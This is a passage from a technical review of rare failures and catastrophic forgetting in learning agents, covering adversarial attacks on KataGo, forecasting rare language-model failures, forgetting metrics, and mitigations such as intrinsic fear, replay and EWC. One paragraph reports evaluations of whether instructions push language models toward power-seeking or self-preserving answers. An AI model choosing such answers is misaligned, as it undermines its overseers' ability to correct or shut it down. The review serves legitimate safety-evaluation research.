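The experiment also tests whether weaknesses carry over between checkpoints. The opponent that beat the latest KataGo also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack on that very early checkpoint didn't work well against the later ones either. Weaker agents may therefore be useful for predicting the final agent's failures only when they are similar enough to it. The trained opponent could adapt as it moved from one checkpoint to the next, but a failure predictor can't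 learn about a new weakness until the agent has failed because of it.

The early checkpoint may have resisted the attack because its moves never led to a ring, so its resistance doesn't prove that KataGo could once defend the ring and later lost that ability.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness and then trained new opponents against the improved programs.

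| Defence | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's extra training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same approach, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The two kinds of extra training worked well against the attacks the program had trained on, but new opponents usually won with variations of the ring that people can handle easily. A separate opponent, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the program from the nine-round experiment, beat that program in 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make some attacks harder.

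A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. In the nine-round experiment, three of the intermediate programs seemed fairly resistant to the opponents trained against them, but the final opponent could beat every version of the program. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier opponents had got stuck during training. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

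A trained opponent's win rate doesn't measure how often a program fails in ordinary games, because the opponent deliberately creates the dangerous position. But the weakness matters if people can exploit it too, and one of the researchers on the original project learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo probably never learned the skill needed to avoid these losses, rather than learning it and then forgetting it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that plays only against itself encounters too few of the positions that an opponent with a different style would create.

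### Extrapolating from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates rare failures from the final model alone, without weaker versions or a trained opponent. A language model that gives a safe answer to a prompt may still have a small chance of giving a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows, and the method forecasts how fast.

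They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a sample. The line relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending it gives a forecast of the highest score in a larger set of n prompts. This relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, which predicts such a line for many distributions.

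Suppose the line gives a highest probability of 10⁻⁶ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

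Some errors were much larger. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which took little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for the keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%.

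A second set of tests measured whether different instructions would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts' average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points when no instructions in the sample had pushed the probability above 50%. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because the small test has not yet shown a failure.

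The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, and the researchers tested it only on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. It also assumes that the probability of failure rises gradually from one prompt to another. If a model has forgotten a skill that only one prompt in a million requires, the ten riskiest prompts in a sample of 1,000 may reveal nothing about that failure.

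*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful prompts to forecast the risk from the other 70%, with good results. But this was an easier test, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. The set also contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would usually put versions of the same request in both groups.

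*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents and trains them so that their results on a small set of new tasks better predict their worst results in a larger set. It also points out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during testing, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous with a physical robot.

Forecasting is harder when nothing after the start is random, because every failure probability is then 0 or 1, with no intermediate values to extrapolate from. An evaluator could instead measure how close the agent came to failing. Biagiola and Tonella did this when an agent had too few training failures for an ordinary predictor. They recorded how near the humanoid robot's abdomen came to the height limits that define a fall, and how far the car strayed from the centre of the track.

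With a measure of near misses, an evaluator can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the probabilities of reaching successive score levels. If one run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the sixth level is one in a million. The evaluator can estimate each step from a modest number of runs. Uesato and colleagues considered related methods unsuitable because their tests recorded only whether the agent had failed, and they used weaker agents to obtain the missing information.

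## Measuring forgetting across checkpoints, tasks and training runs

To measure forgetting, evaluators have to test the same skill at several points in training, since a finished agent's failure rate doesn't show whether the agent used to do better. They also need several training runs, because runs with identical settings can lose different skills.

### A table of scores

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arranged the scores from such tests in a table that researchers still use. Each row is a checkpoint and each column is a skill, so R(i, j) is the agent's score on skill j at checkpoint i. In their experiments, each skill was a separate task, and they tested the network on all tasks each time it finished learning one, so R(j, j) is the score on task j right after training on it.

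Three measures follow from the table. Let N be the last checkpoint.

- *Final forgetting* is the best earlier score minus the last one: max R(i, j) − R(N, j), with the maximum over all i before N.
- *Backward transfer* is R(N, j) − R(j, j), the last score minus the score right after training on the task. A negative value means forgetting.
- The *largest drop* is the maximum of R(m, j) − R(n, j) over all pairs of checkpoints in which m comes before n.

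Researchers usually average each measure over the tasks, but the table below applies the measures to a single skill, which the agent trained on just before the first of four checkpoints.

| Scores at the four checkpoints | Final forgetting | Backward transfer | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

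In the first row, the agent lost most of the skill and then regained much of it. Someone who tested only the last checkpoint would see a score of 0.7 and miss the drop. Comparing the last checkpoint with the first would show a loss of 0.2, a third of the largest drop.

The second row is an example from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), which proposed measuring forgetting from the best earlier score. Training on the second task raised the score on the first skill from 0.7 to 0.8, and backward transfer does not count the later loss of that improvement.

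The agent in the third row has perfect forgetting scores because it never learned anything. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure *intransigence*, the gap between the agent's score right after training on a task and the score of a reference model trained jointly on all the data so far. If the reference model scores 0.9 here, the gap is 0.8.

Both ways of measuring forgetting remain in use. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports both final forgetting and "negative backward transfer", which is backward transfer with the sign reversed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot models that take images and text as input, uses only negative backward transfer and calls it forgetting. Pan and colleagues note that the reference point differs between benchmarks, so two papers' forgetting scores may not be comparable.

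Comparing against the best earlier score overstates forgetting when the tests are short. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 0.5 during training, and an evaluator runs 30 episodes at each of 51 checkpoints. Each score has a standard error of about 0.09, so the best of the first 50 will be around 0.7 by luck. Final forgetting will average about 0.2, although the agent has forgotten nothing. The largest drop will be even bigger, since it can combine a lucky score with a later unlucky one. Backward transfer doesn't have this bias, because the evaluator chooses both checkpoints in advance. To remove it from the other two measures, the evaluator needs to run fresh episodes at the selected checkpoints.

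### Relapses between tests

Researchers can calculate the largest drop only from the checkpoints they tested. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) showed in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* how much infrequent testing can miss. They trained an image classifier on 20 groups of five classes, one group after another, while replaying some old examples. For each earlier group, they recorded the lowest accuracy after the network had learned it.

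This minimum averaged 3.6% when they tested the network every 1,000 updates and 0.5% when they tested it after every update, but average accuracy across all groups at the end of training was 32.9%. The network lost nearly all its accuracy on old groups when it began a new one, then recovered part of it. With 1,000 test images per group, the standard error of a score is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain the drop.

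De Lange and colleagues call this temporary loss the *stability gap*. In an experiment with rotated images of digits, the gap grew as consecutive tasks became less alike. The gap may not matter to someone who deploys only the final network, but an agent that acts while it learns must also act during the gap.

In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in reinforcement learning. Their agents learned five versions of a game in which the player has to find a staircase in a room. Some versions added monsters, traps or darkness. Each agent trained on every version for 300,000 steps and went through the whole series four times.

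Poole and colleagues measured how training on one version changed the return on all five. *Final transfer* is the change in return from before that training to after it, and *worst transfer* is the change from before it to the lowest return during it. They divided both by the best return and multiplied by 10. For a DQN training on the first version, final transfer averaged −0.08 (standard error 0.13), which is indistinguishable from zero. Worst transfer averaged −0.50 (standard error 0.07), a drop equal to 5% of the best return. Because this figure averages over five versions and four cycles, some individual drops were probably much larger.

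The DQN even got worse at the first version while training on it again in the second cycle. Poole and colleagues suggest this happened because its replay buffer still contained steps from the fifth version, which was very different. A forgetting measure that excludes the task currently being trained would miss this decline.

Evaluators should also calculate the largest drop within each run before averaging over runs, because averaging the scores first can understate it. Suppose one run scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 at three checkpoints, and another scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Each run has a largest drop of 0.6, but their average curve is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, with a largest drop of only 0.3.

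### From tasks to probe states

Most benchmarks measure forgetting only across tasks. Continual World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the suites that followed it score a series of tasks on average performance, forgetting and transfer. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports these three scores for three series of robot-arm tasks, with 10 runs each. *Simple Recipe Works* also tests the final model on tasks left out of its training, to check whether it has kept abilities it had from the start.

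A task score still misses losses in states the agent no longer reaches. The same table can reveal them if its columns stand for individual states instead of tasks:

1. Collect a fixed set of *probe states*, for example from an early checkpoint's episodes, another agent's episodes or edits to the game.
2. Save everything needed to restart the simulator in each state.
3. At every checkpoint, switch learning off, start the agent several times from each probe state, and record how often it succeeds.
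4. Calculate final forgetting and the largest drop for each state separately.
5. Repeat the tests with the same probe states in every training run.

Wołczyk and colleagues used a similar design in their NetHack experiment, which restarted agents from saved games. The evaluator should also count the states with a drop of more than, say, 0.5, because an average over the whole set can still hide a loss in some of them.

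The simulator has to restore speeds, hidden opponents and timers as well as the visible screen, because they all affect what happens next. If the agent uses memory or several recent frames, the evaluator has to restore those too, or choose a standard starting value for them. With a physical robot, an evaluator can usually recreate a state only approximately.

The probe episodes must also stay out of the training data. If they entered the replay buffer, the agent would practise the skills being tested, and the measured forgetting would be too low.

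A success criterion needs to give the agent enough time to finish, and some other agent or checkpoint should have met it from the same state. The goal also has to be the same at every checkpoint. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) describe an agent in a four-room building whose goal moves from one room to another between tasks. If the agent can't see the goal, the same observation requires different moves in the two tasks, so no single policy can be right in both.

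Kessler and colleagues distinguish such conflicts from ordinary forgetting. To demonstrate one, they trained a network on images that each contained two digits, first to name the top digit and then the bottom one, with nothing in the input indicating which to name. The network forgot the first task almost completely, even with two established methods for preventing forgetting. Giving each task its own output layer solved the problem. A probe test would record a relapse in such a network, even though its new answers were correct for the new task. Evaluators can avoid this by using only goals that the agent can observe or that never change.

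### Comparing runs and paying for the tests

Suppose three runs have the following scores on one probe state.

| Run | Best earlier score | Last score | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Average forgetting is 0.27, but this doesn't describe any of the three runs. Run A kept the skill, run B lost it and run C never had it. Only A and B could forget the skill, so the rate of forgetting is one in two. However, two of the three runs ended with an agent that lacked the skill. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs learned the skill as well as how many lost it.

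Run C's results are particularly at risk of being misleading when the probe states come from another run's episodes, because run C may never have visited those states. Taking some probe states from each run reduces the problem, as long as every run is tested on the full set.

Adding probe states, checkpoints or runs quickly increases the amount of testing. With 100 probe states, 20 checkpoints, 10 runs and 10 episodes per test, the evaluator has to run 200,000 episodes, or 40 million steps at 200 steps per episode. If each run trained for 2 million steps, testing would take twice as many simulator steps as training, although it would need no weight updates.

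To save compute, the evaluator can first feed the probe states to each checkpoint's network and record its action probabilities, without continuing the episodes. This takes 20,000 network evaluations for the same set. The evaluator can then run full episodes from the states where the preferred action has changed. This method will flag some harmless changes and miss failures that begin a few steps later, so the evaluator should also run episodes from some unflagged states.

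### How many training runs to test

If 10% of training runs end with a certain failure, an evaluator who tests five runs has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding no run with that failure.

| Runs tested | Chance that none has the failure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 29 | 4.7% |

The 3/p rule for clean episodes also applies to runs, so ruling out a 10% failure rate across runs with 95% confidence takes 29 clean runs. More episodes per run don't reduce that number, since 1,000 episodes from each of five agents still test only five networks. If one of five runs fails, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is 0.5% to 72%.

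Someone deploying one particular network needs to know only whether that network fails, so testing it directly is the best use of their time. The share of failing runs matters to someone choosing a training method or planning to retrain the agent regularly, because each new run may end differently.

Averaging over runs makes a rare failure even harder to notice. Suppose method X produces nine agents that succeed from a probe state 95% of the time and one that succeeds 5% of the time, while method Y produces ten agents that each succeed 86% of the time. Both methods average 86%.

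In Poole and colleagues' results, a method that penalises changes to stored Q-values had an average return of 0.53 on the first version of the room game, below the plain DQN's 0.69. But some of the method's ten runs performed well and the others failed entirely, so the average described neither group well.

### Measures of spread and worst-case loss

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measures that separate reliability from average performance. These measures use two quantities. The *interquartile range* is the spread of the middle half of the results, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst results, for example the worst 10%.

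| What varies | Spread | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time within one run | Interquartile range of the changes between tests, within a moving window | CVaR of the changes from one test to the next, and of the fall from the best score so far |
| Training runs | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Episodes of a finished agent | Interquartile range across episodes | CVaR across episodes |

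The interquartile range across runs is zero for both method X and method Y because it excludes the one bad run in ten. The CVaR for the worst 10% is 5% for X and 86% for Y. An evaluator looking for rare failures therefore needs the worst-case measure. With only five runs, however, the worst 10% is just the worst run, and a failure that affects one run in ten will be missed more often than not.

The measure closest to forgetting is the fall from the best score so far, which Chan and colleagues call *drawdown*, a term from finance. For the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the falls are 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the largest is 0.6. The largest fall between neighbouring tests is only 0.5, so a measure of short-term changes would miss the earlier decline from 0.9 to 0.8. Drawdown depends on how often the agent is tested, and Chan and colleagues advise comparing it only between experiments with the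 same testing schedule.

The reliability measures were applied to five methods on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task, and to four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. On the robots, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were similar to each other, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on the measures of reliability across episodes. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

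Other researchers have since adopted some of these measures. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses drawdown to compare how stable individual runs are, on the grounds that an agent with small drawdowns is less likely to suddenly forget what it has learned. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures the spread between runs and the CVaR across a trained agent's episodes.

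But all these studies compute their measures from ordinary performance scores, so they miss latent failures. The formulas work equally well on scores from probe states, where the CVaR across runs would reveal a run that had forgotten how to act in a state none of the agents visits.

### Four ways to park a car

The parking experiment in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the timing of a test can matter. The four tasks were perpendicular parking, diagonal parking at 25° and at 50°, and parallel parking, with 500,000 steps for each. The researchers trained PPO and SAC five times and Drama three times. Drama learns a model of its environment and trains a PPO agent inside that model.

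PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first change of task, while SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. A test at step 1 million, right after the second task, would have shown clear forgetting in PPO and Drama but little in SAC, although SAC also forgot the task by the end of training.

PPO's backward transfer was −0.904. Success rates can't exceed 1, so its average success on the first three tasks must have been below 10% by the end. With elastic weight consolidation, the best result was −0.764.

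The researchers also trained agents on a random mixture of the four tasks. These agents succeeded about as often as agents trained on a single task. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four skills, and the forgetting came from the order of training.

SAC's replay buffer of a million steps could plausibly explain its advantage, but the experiment didn't vary the buffer's size. If it does, SAC should lose the first skill sooner with a buffer of 500,000 steps. Comparing one algorithm from each of three types can't isolate the buffer's effect, because PPO, SAC and Drama differ in many other ways.

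With so few runs, the averages can also miss uncommon outcomes. If 10% of Drama runs kept the first skill, a sample of three runs would have a 73% chance of including none that did.

None of the agents learned parallel parking well, partly because the reward treated a car facing backwards in its space as badly parked. The researchers had designed the reward and tuned the agents' settings for perpendicular parking only. A low final score on parallel parking in the reversed order, where it came first, may therefore reflect poor learning as well as forgetting.

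### Forgetting and the difference between tasks

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* directly tested whether an agent forgets more when the new task is less like the old one. It appeared in 2026, but Emma Graham submitted it as a master's thesis in September 2023, so its statement that nobody had quantified this relationship describes the field in 2023.

Graham's agents had to walk across a network of paths from the westernmost point to the easternmost in as few steps as possible. Each agent trained for 2,500 episodes on an original map, then for another 2,500 on a changed version. Graham tested ten sizes of change and ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity. She measured forgetting as the change in the number of steps the agent took on the original map between the start and end of the second round of training.

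The differences ranged up to about 7,000 steps. On the two simpler kinds of map, average forgetting was high for the most similar pairs, roughly halved as the maps became less alike, and then rose again. The most complex maps showed no visible trend. Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own. Earlier work on supervised networks, which Graham reviews in the thesis, had found that forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity.

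Graham's measure of forgetting makes the result hard to interpret. She took the absolute value of the difference, so shortening a route from 500 steps to 100 would count as 400 steps of forgetting. The agents also chose moves partly at random during the test. Under the rule she used, if the values of two moves differed by 0.05, the agent would pick the better one only about 1.6 times as often as the other. Route lengths could therefore vary widely without any change in what the agent had learned, and the measure would count that variation as forgetting. This could help explain the high scores for nearly identical maps, as could the small number of very similar pairs.

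The agents also used a lookup table rather than a neural network, so interference between states can't explain the results. Instead, the same move from the same point could lead somewhere else on the new map, and learning it overwrote entries that had been correct for the old one. This resembles the conflict that Kessler and colleagues describe.

A better test of task similarity would use a deep network and record improvements and losses separately. It would repeat each walk enough times to average out random variation, and include a control group that keeps training on the original map to show how much the route length varies when the task stays the same.

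## Methods that reduce forgetting, and how well they were tested

A method can reduce forgetting by keeping old examples, limiting changes to the network, or giving different skills their own weights. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by average scores from normal starting states, which provide little information about how the agent would perform in states it no longer visits.

### Intrinsic fear

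Lipton and colleagues designed *intrinsic fear* to stop relapses like those in Adventure Seeker. The agent trains a second network, the *fear model*, alongside its DQN. For a state s, the fear model outputs F(s), the estimated probability of a catastrophe within the next k moves. Someone has to define what counts as a catastrophe, but the agent only needs to recognise one after it has happened.

The number k is the *fear radius*. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent puts the last k states in a *danger buffer* and the earlier ones in a *safe buffer*. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous states, labelled 1, and safe states, labelled 0, even when dangerous states become rare in play.

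The DQN's target becomes

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

or r − λ if the move ends in a catastrophe. The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a step towards the edge earns 0.95, the discounted value of what follows is 40, F(s′) is 0.75 and λ is 40. The penalty lowers the target from 40.95 to 10.95. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

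The fear model never chooses an action, and the DQN can still forget. While the agent stays on the safe part of the hill, F(s′) is close to zero in nearly every target, so the penalty does nothing to keep the Q-values near the edge correct. But if the agent drifts back towards the edge, it receives penalties several moves before a fall and can correct its Q-values in time. This works only while the agent is still learning, and only if the fear radius is large enough to leave time for the correction.

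### The guarantee and what it assumes

Such a penalty could make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this can cost. Let G(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, and G_F(π) the same average after subtracting the fear penalties. Let π* be the best policy for G and π̃ the best policy for G_F. If π* is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, then

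G(π*) ≥ G(π̃) ≥ G(π*) − λε

The proof has three steps:

1. With the penalties in place, π* pays at most λ on at most a fraction ε of its steps, so G_F(π*) ≥ G(π*) − λε.
2. No policy does better than π̃ on the penalised reward, so G_F(π̃) ≥ G_F(π*).
3. Penalties only lower the average, so G(π̃) ≥ G_F(π̃).

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the agent loses at most 0.005 reward per step. With λ = 40, the value used for Adventure Seeker, the limit rises to 0.4 for the same ε. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so at λ = 40 it guarantees nothing once ε exceeds 2.5%.

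The proof also assumes that the fear model is accurate and that the agent finds the best policy for the penalised reward. The same inequalities imply that π̃ enters the danger zone no more often than π*. However, a trained DQN may be far from either policy, and the proof does not cover forgetting.

A second theorem covers a fear model learned from N examples. The loss due to the model's errors shrinks as N grows, but the constants are large. The proof shows that the model's average error is at most 3,200 · (d + log(1/δ)) / N, where d measures the model's flexibility and δ is the chance that this bound fails. If d is 1,000, N must exceed 3.2 million before the bound drops below 1, the highest error rate any classifier can have. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for calculating it.

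### From Adventure Seeker to Seaquest

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear and a fear radius of 5 stopped falling off the hill within 14 plays. In Cart-Pole, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing because their fear models detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to avoid it. The more successful agents often had fear values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20, and the agents then did far better than a plain DQN.

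They also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the reward and reduced the number of lost lives. In Freeway, the plain DQN scored nothing in the time allowed while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly, which is evidence of faster learning rather than less forgetting.

In Seaquest, the reward rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same, so the reward alone would not have shown that the method failed to make the agent safer. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. If good play often involves danger, the game doesn't meet the theorem's condition that the best policy rarely enters the danger zone.

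Counting catastrophes while the agent keeps learning is a better test of relapse than measuring average reward. But every episode began from a normal starting state, so the Adventure Seeker result shows only that the agents stayed on the hill, and we don't know whether they would turn back if placed at the edge.

### Fear learned from 38 examples

Lipton's agent has to experience catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, trained a penalty network in advance on 38 short image sequences that approached a fatal state and 38 that did not. A PPO agent then received a penalty whenever the network's estimated probability that the agent's latest moves were dangerous exceeded a set threshold.

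The method was tested in Sidewalk, a simulated walking task. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, earns a reward only at the goal, and gets no penalty from the environment when it dies.

| Agent | Average episode length (maximum 150) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 115.1 | 0 |
| Penalty above a threshold of 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Penalty above a threshold of 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
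| Penalty above a threshold of 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |
| Penalty based on single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |

The two lower thresholds helped agents survive longer, but the agents almost never reached the goal. For comparison, an earlier method that relied on a known optimal policy earned 0.769. A long episode is weak evidence of skill, because an agent that stood still would last all 150 steps. The penalty based on single images applied nearly all the time, so the agent benefited from ending the episode early.

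Sanchez and colleagues did not test for forgetting. The penalty network finishes training before the agent starts, so it can't forget its examples while the agent trains, but the PPO policy can still change in states the agent stops visiting.

### Replaying old experience

Replaying catastrophic states more often did not help Lipton's DQN, but replay has worked better against forgetting between tasks. The main example is CLEAR, the method that helped the Minecraft agents. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*.

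CLEAR normally trains on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. It applies capped importance weights to the replayed steps and adds the two penalties that keep the network close to its old outputs:

0.01 · KL(μ‖π) + 0.005 · (V − V_old)²

Here μ and π are the recorded and current action probabilities, and V_old and V are the recorded and current value estimates. The buffer has to store μ and V_old as well as the states, actions and rewards.

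Once the buffer is full, CLEAR uses *reservoir sampling* to keep a uniform random sample of all experience so far instead of only the latest steps. Each stored sequence gets a random number, and the buffer keeps the sequences with the highest numbers.

The researchers trained agents on three first-person 3D tasks in rotation. The table shows the average reward over the whole of training.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
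|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, tasks in rotation | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the two penalties | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| CLEAR with a buffer of 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

CLEAR recovered at least 91% of the reward that separate networks earned. A buffer of 5 million frames worked nearly as well as one of 450 million, although training lasted 900 million frames. CLEAR also learned a fourth task about equally well whether it appeared early or late. An agent trained only on replayed data learned that task less well the later it appeared, because the task made up a smaller share of the buffer.

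Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on every task throughout training, including tasks the agent was not practising at the time. Their results are good evidence that CLEAR preserves ordinary performance on a task while the agent trains on others. However, each result covers only three training runs, and the agents always started each task from its usual starting conditions.

The small buffer may also work less well for rare states. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake ten times in 900 million steps. A uniform sample of 5 million steps has a 1 in 180 chance of including each of those mistakes, and a 95% chance of including none of them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the general point that replay protects only what the stored experience preserves. Intrinsic fear avoids this loss by storing dangerous states in a separate buffer.

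### Restarting from failed episodes

An agent can also practise old failures by starting episodes from the points where those failures began. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, tried this with a simulated car that had to reach a target without hitting the boundaries or another moving vehicle. Their PPO agent still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, and they suspected forgetting.

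One method saved the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward. Each later episode had a fixed probability of beginning from one of these states. The agent's value estimates became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve.

The agent did not restart just before a crash, so it could take a different route and never return to the dangerous state. The other vehicle also moved randomly, so the same start might not lead to the same crash. The result is evidence against this method, but it doesn't rule out that practicing from the dangerous states themselves would help.

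Average reward may also have hidden a reduction in crashes. Reaching the target earned 1 point and crashing lost 1, so an agent that succeeds in 85% of episodes and crashes in 15% averages 0.70, ignoring smaller penalties. A more cautious agent might succeed in 80%, crash in 10% and run out of time in the rest. It would also average 0.70, despite crashing a third less often. Ferguson and Law do not report crash rates separately, so it is unclear whether this happened.

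### Protecting important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) needs no old examples once a task is over. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, the method records every weight θᵢ* and estimates its importance Fᵢ. During task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, and λ now sets the strength of protection. The importance Fᵢ comes from the *Fisher information*, the average squared effect of a small change in the weight on the log-probability of the network's outputs.

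The earlier two-state example shows both the benefit and the drawback. The agent has learned the edge state B, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1.25, and now trains only on the safe state A. For a squared error, the importance of each weight at B is the square of its gradient, so it is 0.36 for w₁ and 0.64 for w₂. Training then settles at w₁ = 2/(1 + 0.36λ), while w₂ does not change.

| λ | Q(A, right), correct value 2 | Q(B, right), correct value −1 | Choice at B |
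|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +0.20 | right |
| 1 | 1.47 | −0.12 | left |
| 10 | 0.43 | −0.74 | left |

EWC keeps the agent from walking off the edge, but it also stops the agent from learning the correct value at A. The solution with w₂ at −2.75 fits both states, but EWC does not find it because it protects each weight separately and does not account for how a change in one weight could offset a change in another.

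Protection also depends on which states the method samples when it estimates importance. Suppose B makes up only 1% of the sample and the other states depend on other weights. A λ of 10 then protects B no better than a λ of 0.1 does in the table, and the agent walks off the edge. A skill that the agent stops using before the end of a task may therefore get almost no protection.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC with a DQN that trained on ten Atari games in turn and returned to them several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play or better. The agent without EWC had a total score below 1 across the ten games. The EWC agents learned to play several games, but their total remained below that of ten separate DQNs. The agents also kept a separate replay buffer and a small number of separate weights for each game, so EWC was not their only means of keeping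 the games separate.

Ribeiro, Melo and Dias (2019), in *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also measured how much reducing forgetting impaired new learning. Their policy-gradient agent first learned Space Invaders and Demon Attack together, then trained on a similar game, Phoenix, for 50,000 episodes. The agent had separate output layers for each game, so elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needed to protect only the shared layers.

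| Agent | Space Invaders after Phoenix (533.95 before) | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| No EWC | 80 | 8,587 |
| EWC, λ = 50 | 547.5 | 5,791 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | 439.4 | 6,243 |

EWC preserved most or all of the Space Invaders score, but the Phoenix score was 27–33% lower. The agent with λ = 100, the stronger of the two protection settings, preserved less of its Space Invaders score and did better on Phoenix, although stronger protection should have the opposite effects. Ribeiro and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the difference between the two settings may be due to chance.

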